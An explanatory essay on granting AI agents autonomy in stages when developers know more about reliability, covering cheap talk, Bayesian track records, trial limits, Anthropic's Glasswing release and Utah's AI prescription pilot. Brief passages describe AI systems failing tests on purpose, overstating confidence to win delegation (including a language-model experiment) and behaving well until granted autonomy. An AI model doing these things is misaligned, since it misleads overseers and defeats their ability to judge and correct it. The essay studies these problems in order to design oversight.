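# Granting AI agents autonomy in stages when only the developer knows how reliable they are

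## The overseer's problem and a numerical example

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or making purchases, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An *overseer* decides how much of this work the agent may do before a human looks at it. The overseer may be a regulator, a customer, or a safety team inside the company that built the agent. The *developer* is the firm that builds the agent and gains when people use it. The overseer wants to avoid harm from the agent's mistakes, but the developer usually knows more about how often the agent makes them.

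An agent's *reliability* is the probability that it completes a task without a harmful failure. When one party knows a fact like this and another wants to learn it, economists call the fact the informed party's *type*. The *autonomy level* is how much the agent may do without human approval, from nothing to everything. *Graded deployment* means raising or lowering this level in steps over time. *Commitment* is the overseer's ability to bind itself in advance to rules it may later wish to change. For example, a regulator with commitment can promise wider permissions after a hundred tasks without a harmful failure, and will keep that promise even if it has since grown nervous.

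### Autonomy is a permission

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. Their running example is a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the plan with the agent, works in parallel with it and can take over its share at any moment. At level 3 the agent leads the work, over longer stretches, and the user is a *consultant*, who gives feedback and can pause the agent but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read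 the activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

These levels don't measure skill. A weak agent that runs simple calculations in the background all day ranks much higher than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, likewise distinguishes capability (what an agent can do) from authorization (what the rules let it do). Commercial products already separate the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user can press a keyboard shortcut to switch from approving each action to relying on an automated check, without changing the underlying model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that a single product could run at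 level 1 in ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 in its "deep research" mode.

If autonomy is a permission, someone can limit it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer submits the agent with evidence that it will stay at or below that level, and must renew the certificate when the tools change. But this evidence concerns whether the agent asks for approval when it should. An agent could be certified and still fail often on tasks that don't require approval, so whoever sets the limit also needs some information about the agent's reliability.

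Outsiders have little evidence of how reliable agents are. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found 25 with no published internal safety results and 23 with no information about third-party testing. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so their counts show what outsiders can see, not whether developers are withholding good reliability figures.

### The example

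Suppose an overseer faces a long run of similar tasks. It gains 1 from each task the agent does without approval, loses 20 from each failure, and gains nothing from tasks that a human approves. A reliable agent fails on 1% of tasks and an unreliable agent on 10%. The developer knows which type it has built, but the overseer knows only that the two are equally likely. The developer gains 1 from each autonomous task and nothing from an approved one, whether or not its agent is reliable.

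| Payoff per task | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, full autonomy | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Overseer, human approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, full autonomy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer, human approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the overseer gets 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8 with the reliable agent and 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1 with the unreliable one, for an average of −0.1. An overseer who learns nothing more should therefore require approval, which yields 0. If it could see the type, it would give autonomy only to the reliable agent and get 0.8 half the time, or 0.4 a task on average. Information about the type is therefore worth at most 0.4 a task to the overseer.

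The overseer is also close to granting full autonomy. If it believes the agent is reliable with probability *q*, full autonomy is worth 0.8*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds 5/9, or about 56%, and *q* starts at 50%.

The agent's type affects the decision only when the loss from a failure is between 10 and 100. Below 10, even the unreliable agent should have full autonomy, and above 100, even the reliable one should not. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about an AI system whose values and accuracy are both uncertain. It shows that being willing to delegate every possible decision to the system requires near-perfect alignment with the human's values, whereas delegating one particular kind of problem can make sense even with a good deal of misalignment. The example therefore holds the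 kind of task fixed, since an agent may merit autonomy in sorting email but not in moving money.

The zero for approved tasks is the most doubtful number in the table. It rests on the assumptions that the reviewer catches the failures and that the time spent reviewing cancels out the task's value. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The exact figure may not carry over to other settings, because the testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. But if real reviewers behave similarly, human approval of an unreliable agent is worth less than zero, and the overseer's safe option is riskier than it appears in the table.

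### Why the developer's word carries no information

The overseer cannot learn an agent's type simply by asking its developer. Suppose the overseer grants full autonomy to any developer who calls its agent reliable. The developer of a reliable agent says its agent is reliable and earns 1 a task. The developer of an unreliable agent says the same, because it would earn nothing by telling the truth. Since both give the same answer, the overseer still thinks the odds are even and still expects to lose 0.1 a task.

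More elaborate statements don't help either. Suppose the developer can choose among any number of assurances, none of which directly affects its payoff, and the overseer responds to each by allowing some share of tasks to be done autonomously. Both types of developer want the largest share, so any two assurances that developers actually use must lead to the same share. The overseer's belief averages 50% across those assurances, so at least one of them leaves it at 50% or lower, below the 56% it needs. That assurance leads to no autonomy, so the others don't either. The developer of the reliable agent also loses, because it can't convince the overseer that its agent is reliable.

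Economists call costless messages of this kind cheap talk, and they can sometimes be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she were good at it, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. But the firm learns nothing from what she says if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better. The developer in the example is in the second position, because its payoff depends on the autonomy it gets and not on its type.

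This assumes that every developer lies when it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and in the example the overseer can gain from believing developers even if most of those with unreliable agents lie. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have unreliable agents. If more than 10 of those 50 would admit it, the agents claimed to be reliable will include fewer than 40 unreliable ones and 50 reliable ones, so the overseer gains by believing the claim. But the overseer would have to know how many developers with unreliable agents would admit it, and those who would lie won't identify themselves.

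*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a version in which some agents are honest and the rest are strategic. An AI system knows its chance of success on each task, reports high or low confidence, and collects a fee whenever the user delegates, whatever the outcome. The paper proves that honest reporting by the strategic agents is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident one would look like bad luck, so an agent with a hard task could safely claim confidence. In an experiment, a language model played the agent and was given its true probability of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. The reports still had some value, but the paper calculates that this pattern of reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation.

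To do better, the overseer needs something that differs between the two types. Outcomes differ because the unreliable agent fails ten times as often, so each completed task slightly raises the odds that the agent is reliable. Stakes differ if the developer pays for failures, since it then has a reason to keep an unreliable agent under approval. The overseer can also ask for evidence, such as test results, that the developer of an unreliable agent would struggle to produce. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from settings with hard evidence, where the available messages depend on the facts, and from screening, where the listener commits in advance to how it will respond. In the example, commitment alone doesn't help, because both types would still choose the statement that earned the most autonomy, whatever responses the overseer committed to.

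### Hidden types, hidden actions and who holds the information

So far the developer has concealed a fact that was settled before the overseer decided anything, but it might also conceal what it does afterwards. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave economists the terms *hidden information*, which covers a hidden type, and *hidden action*, which is behaviour one party chooses and the other cannot observe directly.

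A small change to the example separates them. Suppose every agent fails on 1% of tasks if its developer spends 0.2 a task on monitoring, and on 10% if it doesn't. Everyone knows this, so there is no type to discover. The developer still earns 1 for each autonomous task whether or not it monitors, so it will skip monitoring and save the 0.2. Testing the agent before deployment would not help the overseer, because the developer decides whether to monitor after the test. Giving the developer a reason to keep spending on monitoring would help, for instance the prospect of losing autonomy after failures.

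Real agents may pose both problems at once, and Tian shows that removing one does not in general remove the other. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, describe the two requirements as honesty, meaning the agent reports its type truthfully, and obedience, meaning it then does what the overseer recommends. The rules must also deter an agent from lying about its type so that it can disobey later.

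In that paper, the AI system itself has the private information. Its type includes its preferences and capabilities, and the designer knows neither. Tian extends the same set-up to many periods. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, likewise consider an AI that is either aligned with its designer or opposed to it, and that advises on which patients to treat. The designer cannot find out which kind it has and can only limit the damage by choosing what the AI learns about the patients. If 25% of patients need a treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that picks out 1% of them, its bad advice can cause at most 1% to be mistreated.

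The lies to expect depend on whether the developer or the AI system holds the private information. A developer paid per autonomous task wants its agent to look as reliable as possible, but an AI system might prefer to look weak. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide capabilities but not fake them, so it can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its abilities. The agent studied by Arghal and colleagues sometimes has reason to understate its confidence, because a user who then does the task herself never sees the agent fail. The means of control also differ. A regulator can fine a developer, whereas raising an AI system's reward in training need not cost any money, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. The numerical example covers the simpler case, in which the developer knows the agent's type and the agent has no aims of its own.

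There are four main views of what the overseer should do. The first is that it should grant the agent little autonomy at the start and extend it as the agent's record of successful tasks grows. The second is that it should offer developers a choice of terms, designed so that those with reliable agents choose differently from those with unreliable ones and so reveal what they know. The third is that it should grant no autonomy until tests, audits or other evidence support the developer's claim. The fourth and most suspicious view is that a good record proves little if the agent could have shaped it, since an agent that wanted autonomy for bad ends would also behave well until it had it.

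## Extending autonomy on the agent's record

The simplest way to learn from outcomes is to give the agent a little work, count its failures, and give it more freedom if there are few. The overseer doesn't need to understand the developer's motives, see its internal tests, or be able to fine it. The method works even if the developer has misjudged its own agent (a later section examines how often that happens), because the record depends only on how often the agent fails.

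Starting small also limits the loss if the agent turns out to be unreliable. In the example, an overseer that gives an unreliable agent all 1,000 tasks loses 1,000, while one that stops it after ten tasks loses 10. The developer of a reliable agent, who could not convince the overseer by talking, can now do so by waiting a few dozen tasks.

### Bayes' rule on the example

Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment. After every task, the overseer multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by the ratio of the outcome's probability with a reliable agent to its probability with an unreliable one. The probability of a clean task, meaning one without a harmful failure, is 99% with the reliable agent and 90% with the unreliable one, so a clean task multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. A failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1.

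The odds start at 1 to 1. Full autonomy becomes worthwhile at 5 to 4, or 1.25, which is the 56% threshold from before. Two clean tasks bring the odds to 1.21 and a third brings them to 1.33, so three are enough.

| Record so far | Odds that the agent is reliable | Belief | Overseer's expected gain per autonomous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 3 clean tasks | 1.33 | 57% | 0.03 |
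| 10 clean tasks | 2.59 | 72% | 0.30 |
| 31 clean tasks | 19.2 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 31 clean tasks, then 1 failure | 1.92 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 31 clean tasks, then 2 failures | 0.19 | 16% | −0.71 |

Three clean tasks are weak evidence of reliability, because 73% of unreliable agents would complete them too. The overseer's expected gain at that point is tiny, and the overseer should be ready to change its mind. A failure on the fourth task would cut its belief that the agent is reliable to 12%, and the agent would need another 24 clean tasks to bring that belief back above the threshold. In general, it takes 25 clean tasks to offset one failure. After 31 clean tasks, an agent can fail once and keep its autonomy, but a second failure straight afterwards should send it back to human approval.

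A regulator might prefer a fixed rule that everyone can check, such as full autonomy after 31 tasks in a row without a failure. A reliable agent passes with probability 0.99³¹, or 73%, and an unreliable one with probability 0.9³¹, or 4%. A longer trial that allows a few failures does better on both counts. If the regulator reviews 100 tasks and allows up to three failures, 98% of reliable agents pass and only 0.8% of unreliable ones. Over 1,000 tasks, with humans approving the agent's actions during the trial, the 31-task rule is worth about 265 to the overseer and the 100-task rule about 350. An overseer that knew every agent's type from the start would get 400.

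If a streak rule lets an agent start again after each failure, even an unreliable agent will complete 31 clean tasks in a row, after about 250 tasks on average. The overseer therefore has to keep old failures on the record, including those of earlier versions that the developer has resubmitted under a new name.

The overseer also has to notice the agent's failures. Suppose human reviewers catch only 13.6% of them during the trial, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Each task in which they find no failure then multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by about 1.012 instead of 1.1. The overseer needs 19 such tasks to justify autonomy and 239 to reach 95% confidence. If it wrongly assumes that reviewers catch every failure, it will conclude after 31 tasks that the agent is 95% likely to be reliable, when the evidence supports only 59%.

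An organisation can extend an AI's autonomy gradually. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes acting on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process that the organisation already trusts. The weight on the AI rises and falls with a Bayesian estimate of how good its evidence is and how much is at stake. The AI's stated confidence counts for little, which makes sense because an unreliable AI can also state high confidence. In simulations, Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones. It came first when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, which is not very surprising, since it was built to maximise the score used in the comparison. But when the AI's quality stayed poor, it lost to a cruder rule that pulled every recommendation straight back towards the trusted process. That rule exposed the organisation to less bad advice while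 the evidence came in.

All this arithmetic assumes that, for a given type of agent, success on one task doesn't change the odds of success on the next. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the trial as after it. Later sections discuss both assumptions.

### Rare failures need very long records

In the example, 31 tasks provide a lot of evidence about the agent's type because failures are common and the two types have very different failure rates. The same number of tasks provides much less evidence in high-stakes work, where acceptable failure rates are very low. If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, autonomy is worthwhile only when the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

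To be 95% confident of that, the overseer needs a run without failures so long that an agent at exactly the 1 in 10,000 limit would complete it only 5% of the time. Such an agent completes *n* tasks without failure with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tasks. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so it grows in proportion to the stakes. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

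One failure raises the number of tasks required from 30,000 to about 47,000. Many good agents will have such a failure, since even an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

The overseer would need fewer trials if it knew more at the start. Suppose it knew that the agent's failure rate was either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, with even odds. By Bayes' rule, about 3,300 tasks without a failure would make it 95% confident that the rate was the lower one. But an overseer rarely has grounds to rule out all the rates in between, so learning usually takes longer than this example suggests.

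If the trial runs without human approval, an agent at the limit would fail three times on average in 30,000 tasks, at a cost of 10,000 per failure. Human approval, at five minutes a task, would take 2,500 hours, and the reviewers would have to stay alert for a mistake they might see only three times. The overseer could run the trial on tasks where failures cost less, but would then have to assume that the agent fails equally rarely on the expensive ones. Counting outcomes is a good way to govern an agent that sorts invoices, but a poor one when a failure could be catastrophic, because the record would stay clean until the event the overseer wanted to prevent.

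### A model of trial and approval

These calculations don't show how large a trial should be, or why the developer can't be left to choose its size. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out both in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a two-period model that covers the short run and the long run.

A single developer has built an algorithm that it can sell to any number of households in each period. Every user benefits from it, but it may also do harm, and no one knows how much it will do. Some of the harm falls on the users themselves, for instance when the algorithm manipulates them into bad decisions. In the basic model, users expect this harm and pay less for the product. The rest of the harm is external and falls on everyone, as when AI makes fraud easier or politics more polarised.

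An ideal planner would compare the benefit of one more user with the expected harm to all households. If the benefit is larger, the planner would release the algorithm to everyone at once. If it is smaller, each early user is a net loss to society, and the only reason to allow any is to learn whether a full release would be worthwhile later.

A trial with *m* users has a (*m*/κ)^α chance of producing information, where κ is the number of users at which learning becomes certain and α is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of producing information, one with 2,500 has a 50% chance, and one with 10,000 is certain to. The first few users add the most to this chance, so the planner always wants at least a small trial if trials have no fixed cost. If they had one, the planner would drop some algorithms without testing them. If the trial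 produces information, everyone sees the same result and revises their beliefs, although some doubt remains. Otherwise, nobody learns anything and the algorithm stays off the market.

An example with invented numbers shows how the planner chooses the size of a trial. Suppose that each trial user causes an expected net loss of 100, that information would be worth 1 for each of a million households, and that the two periods count equally. A trial with *m* users then has an expected loss of 100*m* and an expected gain of 1,000,000 × √(*m*/10,000), or 10,000√*m*. The gain exceeds the loss by the most at 2,500 users, where the loss is 250,000 and the gain is 500,000.

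The developer would choose differently from the planner because it bears only some of the external harm, or none of it, and is by assumption more optimistic than the rest of society. If it put the loss at 50 a user instead of 100, it would run the trial on 10,000 people. In other cases it would skip the trial and release the algorithm to everyone, or keep selling it after a result that would lead the planner to withdraw it. A developer that bears none of the external harm never runs a trial as long as customers are willing to pay.

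#### Why taxes on harm fail

The standard remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues consider two versions.

The regulator could wait and charge the developer for the damage that occurs. If both hold the same beliefs about the risks, this works perfectly, because the developer's expected profit equals society's expected net benefit. But an optimistic developer expects a small charge, and if it is sure there will be no external harm, the charge has no effect on what it does. Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further, since a developer whose payments can't exceed its revenue can ignore any damage above that amount.

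Alternatively, the regulator could tax the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. This can work only if the regulator knows what the developer believes. Those beliefs affect how much harm the developer expects to suffer itself and how much it hopes to gain from a trial, and the tax has to correct for both. The correct tax is higher for a more optimistic developer, so if the regulator asked, many developers would pretend to be pessimistic. In the running example, the developer instead exaggerates how safe its agent is.

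If the regulator sets one per-user tax rate for all developers instead of asking them what they know, it can still achieve the right outcome in the second period by charging either nothing or the full price of the product. In the first period, however, a uniform rate leads the most optimistic developers to test on too many people and others to test on too few.

#### Why a limit on numbers works

The proposed solution is to limit the number of users. In the first period, the regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it permits a trial of the planner's preferred size, which is 2,500 users with the numbers above. In the second period, it reviews the results, then either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

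This achieves the planner's optimum without the regulator learning anyone's beliefs. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and ends up running exactly the trial the regulator wants. The regulator doesn't need to make promises, since at each stage it does what it thinks best at the time. A later section covers whether real regulators withdraw products when they should.

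The contrast with taxes applies only to taxes that rise in proportion to sales. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the planner's numbers. It works just as well, but it is in effect a limit on numbers, enforced by a fine.

The result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that a release can be reversed. If nobody can undo the first release, the regulator can't act on what a trial shows, so it should permit or ban each algorithm based on its expected value. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

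The case for a limit also depends on the developer being more optimistic than the regulator. A developer more worried than the regulator would test on fewer people than the limit allows, and a limit can't make it test on more. The analysis also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's more optimistic view turns out to be correct, the compulsory trial has kept a good product from most people for a whole period.

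The model's most important assumption for granting autonomy to agents is that the developer doesn't know whether its agent is reliable, whereas in the running example it does. Guerreiro and colleagues say explicitly that the trial produces information neither side has, and that developers and regulators honestly disagree about the risks. They add that billing for actual damage performs well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two sides otherwise agree about the risks. A trial would still help an overseer when the developer has private knowledge, since a failure counts the same whether or not the developer expected it. But a developer that knows its agent is unreliable has a reason to interfere with the trial, for example by steering easy cases into it. The model rules this out, because the trial's result is a public signal that depends only on the number of users and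 on luck.

### Project Glasswing

Guerreiro and colleagues point to a real release that seems to fit their theory. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as a restricted release meant to reveal risks before wider deployment, which developers in their theory sometimes choose. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had published a version of the theory a year before. They recall that when they first presented it, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society.

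Anthropic gave a different main reason. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the company wanted defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

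Anthropic did promise a public report within 90 days, and it wrote in Mythos Preview's system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, that the findings would inform the release of later models. But it had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It intended to develop safeguards against misuse and test them first on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic then widened access in two ways. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and it invited about 150 more organisations to join. General release still had to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes the eventual public release of Claude Fable 5, which passes questions on topics such as cybersecurity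 to a weaker model. The restricted group got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic has kept this split in the current versions, offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Anthropic reached the general public by changing the product, whereas the regulator in the model does so after learning that the original product is less harmful than it feared. The model's trial users are ordinary households. Glasswing could hardly have produced the same finding, because Anthropic chose organisations that defend software, and the harm it worried about comes from people who attack it. Anthropic learns very little about what criminals would do with a hacking tool by seeing JPMorganChase use it well. Glasswing is good evidence that a developer will voluntarily restrict a release, but weaker evidence that a restricted release can show whether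 a wide one would be safe.

### Whether learning favours speed

Running a trial also involves deciding how fast to proceed, and economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning should speed up or slow down the adoption of AI. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two papers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society finds out about the risk of disaster simply as time passes. That gives it a good reason to wait, since a later decision will be better informed. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans assumes that society learns by using the technology. It then learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be the better choice if it is reversible.

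These conclusions are compatible because they depend on where the information comes from, which varies with the kind of failure. Researchers can find some flaws in a laboratory without deploying the agent, but others appear only when real customers type things that no tester thought of.

In the running example the record grows only with use, so Gans's assumption fits better. An agent that does 100 tasks a day needs 300 days to complete 30,000, and one that does 10,000 a day needs three. But the faster agent can do a lot of damage in those three days, before the record is complete. That is tolerable if the overseer can undo the damage as well as revoke the permission. The overseer can take away an agent's access to a bank account in a second, but getting the money back may be harder.

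Changing the limit during a trial is one way to get some of the speed without all of the risk. The formula for the best trial assumes that the regulator knows how quickly a trial produces information, but it may not. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), study a regulator that is unsure how firms learn. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of the result, the robust policy is an adaptive sandbox, a controlled trial in which the limit on quantity changes over time. Robust here means that the policy protects the regulator even if it has guessed wrongly about how firms learn.

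A much simpler rule, not taken from that paper, shows how a moving limit can contain the damage. At each stage, the agent may attempt as many new tasks as it has already completed without a failure. After 250 clean tasks, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 250, so the next 250 tasks should bring no more than three failures on average. The same bound of three applies to the next 500 tasks after 500 clean ones, and to the next 1,000 after 1,000. The plausible damage per stage stays level while the agent's workload doubles, and seven doublings raise the workload from 250 tasks to 32,000. If the agent fails, its limit stays the same or is lowered until its record has recovered.

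### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a staged system of this general kind for medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular regulations so that a company can test an AI product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic to use its AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. Either side can end it at any time for any reason.

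The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The state described the three phases of the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter of 21 April:

| Phase | What the physician does |
|---|---|
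| One | Reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Reviews renewals soon after the system has issued them |
| Three | Checks a random sample |

The pilot moves to the next phase only after the system has shown consistent safety in the current one. The letter to the board gives no number of cases for this. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives the threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles renewals in that class by itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from JAMA Health Forum, gives it as the first 250 patients. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients spread over all of them would leave some drugs with hardly any reviewed cases.

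Counting by class makes more sense, since a system that handles blood pressure pills well may handle antidepressants badly. But 250 renewals is a modest sample. If physicians found no harmful errors in it, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful errors in that class was below 1.2%. That could still mean more than 100 harmful errors in every 10,000 renewals.

Doctronic's position is close to the developer's in the example. It charges $4 for each renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so it earns more when it renews more prescriptions. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But Doctronic's two founders co-wrote that study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the state was right to start counting again from zero.

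After about three months, the pilot was still in Phase One. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

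TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it overcautious in 31% of them.

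What this record shows depends on what counts as a failure. If every disagreement over a renewal counts, the system fails 9% of the time, which would mean more than 20 failures in 250 renewals, and it looks much like the unreliable agent in the example. If only serious harm counts, it has no known failures. Physicians also disagree among themselves, and *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of error, and the state was sensible to grade each disagreement by risk. But grading brings back some of the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid, and Doctronic supplied the early analyses itself. The state has since started an independent evaluation, arranged for a third party to validate the company's data, and taken one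 drug off the list.

Another gap in the evidence is that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a side effect and nothing else in the file pointed to one, the reviewer might well have approved the renewal, and the case would have been recorded as a success.

The sharpest objection came from physicians. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of Phase One, but it does not settle the board's worry about what happens when a physician no longer reviews renewals first.

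The later phases will also produce evidence more slowly. In Phase One, every renewal adds a reviewed case to the record. If physicians in Phase Three checked one renewal in 20, it would take 600,000 renewals to collect the 30,000 reviewed cases needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The state would still hear about some of the worst errors from patients and pharmacists, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of. But if a patient slowly gets worse on the wrong dose, perhaps nobody will ever connect this with a renewal.

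## Making the developer's choice reveal reliability

If the developer already knows how often its agent fails, the overseer may not need to wait for the agent to build a long record. It can instead offer terms that are worth more to the developer of a reliable agent than to the developer of an unreliable one. The overseer can then learn about the agent's reliability from whether the developer accepts, before the agent has done any tasks. Economists call this *screening*.

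Both developers want autonomy equally, so the terms have to burden one more than the other. The obvious way to do that is to tie the terms to failures.

### A penalty for each failure

Suppose the overseer offers full autonomy to anyone but charges the developer a penalty *F* for each failure. The developer of a reliable agent expects to earn 1 − 0.01*F* per task, and the developer of an unreliable agent expects 1 − 0.10*F*. Autonomy becomes unprofitable for the developer of an unreliable agent once *F* exceeds 10, and for the developer of a reliable one once it exceeds 100. At any penalty in between, developers of reliable agents accept the offer and the others keep their agents under human approval. The overseer earns 0.8 per task from half of the agents, or 0.4 on average, which is as much as it would earn if it could see every agent's type.

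The overseer can set this penalty without knowing what share of agents are reliable. The penalty also need not equal the damage, since a penalty of 11 separates the developers as well as one of 20 does. Missed failures matter less too, because a larger penalty can make up for them. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of failures, as supposed earlier, a penalty of 90 would still average about 12 per failure, which is enough.

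Penalties also work quickly when failures are rare. Any penalty between 1,000 and 10,000 would immediately separate an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000. Telling them apart by their records took about 3,300 clean tasks. But the developer has to be able to pay the penalty, so higher stakes require a richer developer instead of a longer record.

The same penalty can also deal with hidden action. In the earlier variant where the developer chooses whether to monitor its agent, monitoring costs 0.2 per task and saves 0.09*F* in penalties, so it is worthwhile once *F* exceeds about 2.2. Keeping unreliable agents out requires an *F* of 10, so a penalty can be large enough to make developers monitor their agents but too small to reveal which agents are reliable.

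All of this relies on the developer knowing how reliable its agent is. An overconfident developer would accept the penalty, then pay more than it expected because the agent failed often. A later section discusses this problem.

### When penalties are capped

Developers can go bankrupt, or they can refuse to sign contracts that promise how their agents will perform. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that AI providers will resist such promises because unwanted autonomous actions are so unpredictable. It suggests that regulators could strengthen customers' bargaining position by requiring regulated firms to obtain these promises from their suppliers. A refusal is hard to interpret, though, because the provider may know that its agent is unreliable or may not know how reliable it is.

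Suppose the largest penalty the overseer can impose is 5. The developer of the unreliable agent now expects 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 from each autonomous task, so it accepts the offer, and the penalty no longer separates reliable agents from unreliable ones. The overseer can still get their developers to make different choices by adding a supervised track, in which a human approves every task and the overseer pays the developer for taking part.

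| Developer's expected payoff per task | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous track, penalty of 5 per failure | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Supervised track, payment of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Staying away | 0 | 0 |

A menu like this has to meet two conditions. *Participation* means that each developer expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. *Incentive compatibility* means that each does best by choosing the track meant for it. If the payment were below 0.5, the developer of the unreliable agent would choose autonomy, and if it were above 0.95, the developer of the reliable agent would choose supervision. The smallest payment that works is 0.5, plus a small amount to break the tie.

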